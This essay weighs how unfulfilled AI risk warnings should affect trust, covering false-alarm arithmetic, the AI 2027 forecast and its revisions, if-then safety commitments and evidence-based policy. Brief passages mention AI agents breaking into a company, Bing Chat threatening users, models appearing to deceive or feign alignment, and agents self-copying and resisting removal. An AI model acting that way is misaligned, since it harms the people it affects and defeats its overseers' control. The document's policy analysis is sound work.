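In the last row, one success raises trust to 98% only because we assume the alarmist's harms have a 0.1% chance of happening, which makes a lucky success very unlikely. If the alternative were a mild exaggerator, who gives a 5% chance to harms whose true chance is 2%, a success would raise trust to just 71%. The starting point of 50% is also an assumption. Listeners who begin with different opinions of a speaker can see the same failure, reason correctly and still disagree.

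The listener may also suspect that the speaker inflates the numbers for gain. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, examines this problem using two competing AI developers. Each has private evidence of danger and must decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show the evidence to its rival. A developer that shares only its most alarming evidence can undermine the rival's trust in all of it, and even a compelling warning may then fail to lead to joint action. The paper's model is mathematical and uses no data from real companies, but its assumption about suspicion is realistic, since commentators in September 2026 accused AI companies of talking up the danger before selling shares.

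### Ninety-nine false alarms

The calculations so far concern belief. Whether a warning was worth giving also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed threat. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people should expect many false alarms for every real wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth shouting whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, which can mean up to ninety-nine false alarms for each real attack. She also points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now accuse someone of crying wolf for voicing alarm about something that turned out fine.

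Her numbers assume that the alarm always saves the flock. If it works only half the time, the limit drops to forty-nine.

The most serious reply is that false alarms also burden the neighbours, who have to get out of bed for sheep that are not theirs. If losing the flock would be only ten times as bad for them as a wasted night, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If one alarm in twenty is real, the shepherd is right to keep shouting, but the neighbours are also right to stay in bed. When a wolf does come, it eats the sheep even though nobody has made a mistake. Teaching the neighbours about probability would not help. The shepherd would have to pay them to come or ask for something easier, such as looking out of the window.

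The neighbours may also know better than the shepherd what they lose by responding. If they run out ten times during the harvest, they may lose part of the crop, and an expert on wolves is not necessarily a good judge of that loss. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are in a similar position when they propose a rule. They know more than most people about what models can do, but the developers, small companies and users who would bear the burden of the rule often understand its drawbacks better. Supporters of a ban on Llama 2 would have lost very little from it.

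Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered Nassim Taleb's criticism of Tetlock's tournaments for superforecasters by arguing that the two sides had different aims. The tournaments reward people for predicting real events without raising many false alarms, while Taleb wants to alert people to dangers that could bring down a whole system, even if that means many false alarms. Both aims are reasonable, but a person who pursues Taleb's should not expect the reputation for accuracy that comes from pursuing Tetlock's.

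Grace's ratio becomes less useful as the harm grows. If extinction is millions of times worse than a false alarm, the same reasoning would justify millions of false alarms, and almost any warning about extinction would meet the standard. Judging a warning then depends entirely on the estimated probability, which for extinction is the number experts disagree about most.

### When one failure counts against a different warning

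The Bayesian example concerns one speaker and one kind of subject. An unfulfilled warning is reason to doubt another only to the extent that the two share something that could have caused the failure, such as the speaker, the reasoning, or the kind of AI capability.

Suppose a listener thinks each of two warnings has a 50% chance of coming from sound judgement. The first warning gives a harm an 80% chance of happening, and the harm does not appear. Trust in the first warning falls to 17%. If the two warnings are unrelated, trust in the second stays at 50%. If the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that they are linked, so that both come from sound judgement or neither does, trust in the second should drop to about 43% (0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 50%). With an 80% chance of such a link, it should drop to about 23%.

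The people who warned about election deepfakes in 2024 only partly overlap with those who warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. Officials, journalists and campaigners for fair elections gave most of the deepfake warnings. AI researchers and company executives have led the warnings about loss of control, and many of them had said little about elections.

The warnings about deepfakes and loss of control rest on different reasoning. People who feared deepfakes expected that fakes would become common because they were cheap to make, and would then deceive many voters. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the last step was wrong. The argument about loss of control is that developers cannot reliably make a capable system do what they intend, which does not depend on how voters respond to fake videos.

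The warnings also concern different capabilities. A deepfake tool produces an image or a voice when someone asks for one, while the fear of losing control of AI mostly concerns agents. The Hugging Face intrusion, unlike any election result, is direct evidence about agents.

For these reasons, the failure of the deepfake warning should only slightly weaken the credibility of the warning about loss of control. It still matters somewhat because both warnings share an assumption that people who warn about AI often make, that harm will quickly follow once a model can do something. Deepfakes ran into an obstacle outside the technology, the difficulty of reaching and persuading people, and novices in the 2025 laboratory trial ran into another, the practical work. Anyone who predicts that loss of control will lead quickly to catastrophe should explain what obstacles stand in the way and how an AI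 system would get past them. Listeners can reasonably discount a warning that lacks this explanation, whoever gives it.

Listeners may not draw these distinctions, especially when speakers use the same words for small and large dangers. *Should we cry "wolf"?* describes shepherds who notice a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they shout, the villagers will think they mean a wolf that could eat everyone, decide that they are lying, and ignore them next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about extinction from AI, fear the same sequence. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the book's website, they suggest that people will dismiss the first sign of a danger because the system is still weak, then dismiss later signs because everyone dismissed the first. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot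 was conscious. The sequence is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

The tests for whether one warning's failure counts against another also apply when a warning comes true. Supporters of regulation who say that the unfulfilled warning about deepfakes is no evidence about loss of control cannot also claim that AI's success at hacking proves the warning about biological weapons.

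### "The next model will be dangerous"

Critics have an objection that is harder to answer than any single failed forecast. Each time a model turns out to be safe, the people who warned about it can say that the danger lies in the next one, so no evidence could ever count against them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, accuses them of using theories that nobody can refute to hide a lack of evidence. Yudkowsky left himself open to this charge in an earlier essay, which Grace (2021) paraphrases as saying that no development in AI will ever prove the danger clearly enough for open alarm to stop being embarrassing. If that is right, the public should not expect a decisive sign before the catastrophe, but a person with a groundless fear could say the same.

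The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that safe results from weak AI systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had never predicted death at the lower doses, only said that nobody knew whether they were safe. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety bills make the patient's mistake when they point out that earlier and smaller models proved harmless.

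Alexander also sees the danger of excusing everyone whose warnings fail. His other character, Penny Panic, says before every election that if one party wins, it will cancel elections and rule by dictatorship. The party wins repeatedly and never does either. The doctor deserves a hearing each time because every drug becomes toxic at some dose, and the chance of reaching that dose rises as the dose increases. Nothing similar makes a dictatorship more likely at each election, so Penny's listeners should go back to whatever they believed before she spoke.

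AI is more like the drug, since models do become more capable. The finding that hackers gained little from AI in early 2024 was out of date within two years. But the analogy assumes that AI must become toxic at some level of capability, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. Few people doubt that much stronger AI could help criminals, but many doubt that it would escape human control and kill everyone.

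How long a result stays reassuring also depends on why the harm did not appear. If the model was too weak to cause it, the result stops being reassuring when a better model arrives. If something outside the model prevented it, such as the difficulty of reaching voters, the result may still hold for better models.

Both sides tend to forget, when it suits them, that the behaviour of current models may reveal little about future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strange responses of today's models to bizarre prompts as a hint of how smarter ones might act. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answers that this shows little about future systems, because nothing suggests that they will face inputs chosen to make them fail. That may be correct, but a critic who sets aside alarming evidence from current models should be equally careful with reassuring evidence.

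A warning can be deferred honestly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the first truly dangerous model will appear in one of the next ten generations, split evenly at 5% each. If the first five pass safely, half of the dangerous possibilities are gone, and the researcher's estimate for the whole set of ten should fall from 50% to 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75). Yet the chance that the next generation is the dangerous one has risen from 5% to 6.7% (0.05 ÷ 0.75), because fewer possibilities remain. So after each safe model the researcher can truthfully say that the next is more likely to be dangerous than the last one was, but must also admit that the warning as a whole has become weaker and, if all ten pass safely, that it was wrong.

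The unfair version keeps the 50% estimate but restarts the ten-generation period each time. A researcher could sincerely believe this if each generation carried the same risk of about 6.7%, but listeners should then count every safe generation as another unfulfilled warning. After ten safe generations, someone who began with even odds between this researcher and the alarmist of the earlier example should be down to about 34%.

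Deferring a predicted danger is fair when the speaker has given a reason why the risk rises with capability, has said in advance how far ahead the danger might lie, and lowers the overall estimate of risk as more models turn out to be safe. The speaker should also move the threshold only for a reason that would have seemed good before the latest result came in. Evidence that a test was too easy is such a reason if other people can check the test, but the mere fact that the model passed is not.

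Counting model generations is too crude, because companies decide what to call a new generation and some releases improve far more than others. A speaker would do better to name an ability that outsiders can measure, such as an AI agent's ability to copy itself to another company's computers and keep running there for a week while defenders try to remove it. If models had this ability for several years and no serious harm followed, the speaker would have to explain why, and could no longer just tell people to wait for the next model.

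## Stating warnings and writing rules that can survive an error

Naming a measurable ability in advance is one way for a speaker to be wrong without looking dishonest. Advocates, researchers and companies have proposed several others, which change either the wording of the warning or the rule. Most have been at least partly tried since 2023.

### Hedged warnings

The easiest change is to say how likely a harm is and defend the rule as a precaution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* does this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that people will eventually build such a system, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Nothing that happens in the next five years could discredit someone who argues this way.

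The drawback is that if five years pass without the harm, the same person can make the same argument about the next five. A legislator also can't tell from the argument whether a 1% chance justifies a reporting requirement or a ban.

Hedges also tend to get lost when others repeat a warning. Senator Blumenthal dropped the conditions from Amodei's 2023 warning about biology, and a journalist shortened his 2026 warning about a botnet. Both changes left Amodei with a bolder claim to defend than he had made.

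Hedged warnings can be enough for fairly light measures. SB 53 became law although it records only a "concern" that AI "could" have dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4 while admitting that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Some advocates object that careful language does not move politicians. The road-salting experiment gives this some support, because people who saw a modest probability of frost salted less often even when salting was worthwhile. Neither hedged nor confident warnings have persuaded American legislators to ban the training of larger models.

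### A forecast that can be scored

A probability is more useful if someone checks it later. Take the warning that "AI could soon help ordinary people make biological weapons". It does not say who counts as ordinary, how much help matters or when "soon" ends. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) supplies some of the missing detail. It describes a likely attacker as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant experience, and it suggests that a "substantial" chance of success could mean more than 10%. Since nobody can test this with a real weapon, the forecast has to refer to a harmless substitute. It might look like this:

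| Vague warning | Forecast |
|---|---|
| "AI" | the best models on sale when the trial starts, with their safeguards off |
| "could" | a 30% chance |
| "soon" | in a trial that starts before the end of 2028 |
| "help" | at least 10% of people with AI succeed, and at least twice the share of those with only the internet |
| "ordinary people" | college-educated adults with no relevant laboratory experience |
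| "make biological weapons" | build a harmless virus from its genetic sequence within six months |

The 30% is only an example. The forecaster should also name a person or body to judge the result, and agree that the question is void if nobody runs the trial. Otherwise the forecaster could lose credibility because nobody paid for an experiment.

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says so can expect an average of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), while one who says 80% to get attention can expect 0.46. Exaggeration shows up in a forecaster's average score over many questions, but the score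 on a single question is little evidence of it.

Scoring has a political drawback, which is that opponents can quote the misses. The best-known example is the scenario *AI 2027*.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate programming and then AI research. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

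Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast, and Kokotajlo more or less meant it that way. In the forum discussion *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a contributor asked whether the short timeline had been chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed it, but that he now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028, about a year later than before. His co-author Eli Lifland had been more cautious from the start, with a median date of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The year in the title was therefore not every author's median estimate.

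In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. Officials who opposed AI regulation took this as proof that AGI was not imminent. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo called this and a similar post by David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI czar, "deranged and/or dishonest".

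Kokotajlo had changed his estimates again by the time the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. In the article, he also reported that Krishnan was angry at having been sold a false story, and argued that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy.

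Krishnan had some reason to feel misled if he had taken 2027 as a firm date, and a forecast deserves less weight when its own author has moved the date later. But nobody could have proved it wrong in 2025, before the year in the title had begun. Marcus should face the same test for his own clear forecast that AGI would not come during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in their scenario. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's speed, companies would have an *automated coder* in mid-2027. They define this as AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo put the date at early 2028 if the speed is 60%.

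They judged that the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones. They admitted several misses, including that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects and that leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had supposed. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though they suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

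The grading is a good example of admitting mistakes, but it has weaknesses as evidence. The authors graded their own work, and the grade depends on which measures they include. The score for *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, was much lower than the others. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone speaking for the authors said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the factor at the start of the scenario.

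Nobody can measure that factor well. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo expected the gain above 1 to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. For the gain to grow from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. That is nearly a year after the mid-2027 date based on the scenario's pace. The group's full model is more complicated and allows for faster growth, but the gap shows how much the date depends on the method.

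An automated coder is also not AGI, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, so he saw a 40% chance that even this step would take longer. The August update supports the early part of the scenario and is good evidence that Krishnan was too quick to dismiss it. It does not test the later part that frightened readers, in which people lose control of AI.

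The forecasters also announced that all their later forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to separate technology from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI development and no automated coder appears, the forecasters can say that the condition was not met.

Their public revisions did not end their influence. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. Senators were still willing to hear him, though that does not mean they believed him.

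### If-then rules and review clauses

Legislators can write a rule that does not depend on a forecast. An *if-then rule* imposes a duty only once someone has observed a stated capability or event. In the basic form given in the Carnegie paper, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if it does not. In the paper's example, advice from the model would give the attacker with $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

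Such a rule can appeal to people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, because those who expect it within a year expect the safeguards to follow soon, while those who think it will never come expect little more than some testing.

The 2025 laboratory trial of novices was similar to an experiment the Carnegie paper had described, in which novices would do laboratory tasks on a harmless substitute. The trial found no clear benefit from AI, so it would not have triggered the duty for the models of the time. The rule would have remained in place for the next model, and its supporters would not have had to explain a failed warning.

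Not every harm fits this design. The Carnegie paper excludes harms that build up through many small incidents. That would rule out the loss of trust that some people blame on election deepfakes, since no single video marks the point where that harm begins.

A more serious weakness is that the observation may come too late. The laboratory trial's results came out about six months after its last session, when companies were already selling newer models. In July 2026, many people learned that AI agents could cooperate to break into another company only because agents had done it. The Carnegie paper suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards start when simpler tests show a model getting close. This helps, but it brings back part of the original problem, because a safeguard that starts before anyone has shown the danger may later look like a response to a false alarm.

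People may also fail to act when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 that would have paused AI development once models seemed to deceive people or to pretend to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all the rule's conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. The example shows how easily a company can get used to behaviour that once sounded alarming, though not what people would have agreed to in 2020, because someone who writes such a rule afterwards can choose conditions to fit.

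Anthropic's own policy is a better test because the company wrote it in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that falls behind would be less able to promote safety. It did not lower any of its existing protections.

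Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. It therefore had trouble with the condition in its if-then commitments as well as with the promised response. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, though he gave it credit for saying so openly. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that people had understood the old policy as unconditional. The Carnegie paper had predicted in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities. A company that abandons an if-then commitment loses credibility for breaking a promise, even if no forecast was wrong.

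A law would be harder to abandon, but legislators also need a way to loosen a rule that proves unnecessary. A *review clause* sets a date or an event after which they must reconsider the rule or let it lapse. In March 2025, Anthropic adopted a private version of this idea, a general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds.

A clause that lets a law lapse has to state what evidence would be enough. Suppose a law lapses if studies find no clear effect of AI on novices. A study with ten participants would almost certainly find none, and the law would lapse for no good reason. A better clause would require a trial that can rule out an effect of a stated size. If 6% of novices succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. The 2025 trial had fewer than 80 in each. At the same cost per person, a trial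 of 1,000 people would cost about $12 million, a large sum for a university but not for a government.

### Whether to demand evidence first

If-then rules and review clauses both need someone to collect evidence. Researchers disagree about whether legislators should wait for that evidence before they regulate. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good, so they recommended research first, including research on marginal risk. The ban that some advocates wanted on open models like Llama 2 would not have met that standard, and in hindsight rejecting it looks right.

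Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a clean record can mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded. Companies that regulation would affect also do or fund much AI research. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

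They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics in the 1960s. This is the weakest part of their case, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the best trial of whether AI helps novices with biological work found no clear benefit. Even when people demand evidence in bad faith, the evidence may not exist.

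The most useful point Casper and colleagues make is the distinction between substantive and process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a kind of model. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, for example by making them register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence.

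They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. They consider the burden on companies light because leading developers had already promised to take some of these measures, but they probably underestimate it for smaller developers. American courts may also object to rules that force companies to publish information, as they did with California's law on social media companies.

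The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In July 2025 a larger group, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts could prompt governments to gather more. A month earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned around the time of his SB 1047 veto, counted modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. SB 53, which became law that September, consists mostly of process rules.

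Events in 2026 favour process rules. OpenAI asked the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in to examine only one week, so a duty to let outsiders inspect the records would have been useful even if none of the earlier warnings about AI agents had been right.

### Arguing from the largest stakes

Advocates can also avoid unfulfilled warnings about concrete harms by stating their real worry instead. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urges in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear AI will kill everyone say so plainly, especially in Washington. He describes a dinner where the boldest thing his fellow guests dared tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a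 much bigger worry.

Soares applies the argument to SB 1047, which he had advised its drafters to present openly as a response to the threat of extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares concluded the opposite. He thinks politicians saw an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because nobody who believed everyone was about to die would ask for annual safety reports. He admits the veto fits both views. Newsom's stated objections support neither view very well, since he accepted that catastrophe was possible and complained about which models the bill covered.

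His main evidence is the praise he and Yudkowsky received for their book before publication. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Endorsing a book also doesn't require voting for anything. In the 2025 survey that ranked messages about AI, those about existential risk came last, so an argument that persuades a few officials in private may still fail with voters.

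Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends the opposite strategy, arguing that researchers can reduce any existential risk by dealing with harms such as facial recognition and faked images, without making extinction a global priority. This keeps the argument on things that people can observe. But a law on faked images does nothing about an AI agent that escapes its test environment, so someone whose main fear is loss of control has little reason to accept this strategy.

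In 2023, when the extinction statement was new, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies extreme risks from AI, saw a different danger in Soares's approach. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have enjoyed the benefits of AI and suffered some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had supported it would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching. He advised advocates to say clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with people concerned about present harms. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would think the warnings foolish, which he accepted was plausible.

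So far both have been partly right. After only one disappointing model and some revised dates, Krishnan and Sacks reacted much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. A year later, AI agents had broken into a real company, which made it harder to call the warnings silly.

Marcus thinks predictions of imminent AGI did harm before anyone could test them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that they worked as free advertising for AI companies and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He suspects this helps explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic to allow military uses it had refused. He also expects a boy-who-cried-wolf problem when real AGI arrives. The link to Hegseth is speculative, since Hegseth could want AI for what it already does. But Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* gives Marcus some support. After reading it, Vance was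 asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance took the question seriously, but the scenario had not persuaded Vance to support a rule.

Marcus objects mainly to the dates, and the argument from AGI does not depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI within even 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on safety. Marcus also wants far more safety work, and thinks that 10 to 20 years is not long.

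By 2026 members of Congress were arguing from both concrete harms and existential risks. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April House roundtable that began with subjects such as federal workers' use of chatbots and moved on to existential fears. Semafor reported that in September Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, while Senator Ted Cruz was working with colleagues from both parties on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Cruz had previously argued that regulation would put the United States behind China. His bill had broader support than Sanders's, which suggests that concrete harms are a better basis for legislation. But that summer's security incidents may have changed more minds than either kind of argument.

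Advocates who base their case on AGI can still agree in advance on when to reconsider. The essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that if the world in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people should pause and seriously rethink their focus on doom. The essay does not define "basically" precisely and asks readers for suggestions. One possible test is whether the automated coder has arrived, since the group behind *AI 2027* has defined it and expects it at about that time. If no AI company would give up its human programmers by the end of 2028, and nobody had deliberately slowed development, Kokotajlo would have to lengthen his estimates again. That would be a reason to stop telling legislators that AGI is only a year or two away, though it would not show that AGI is safe.
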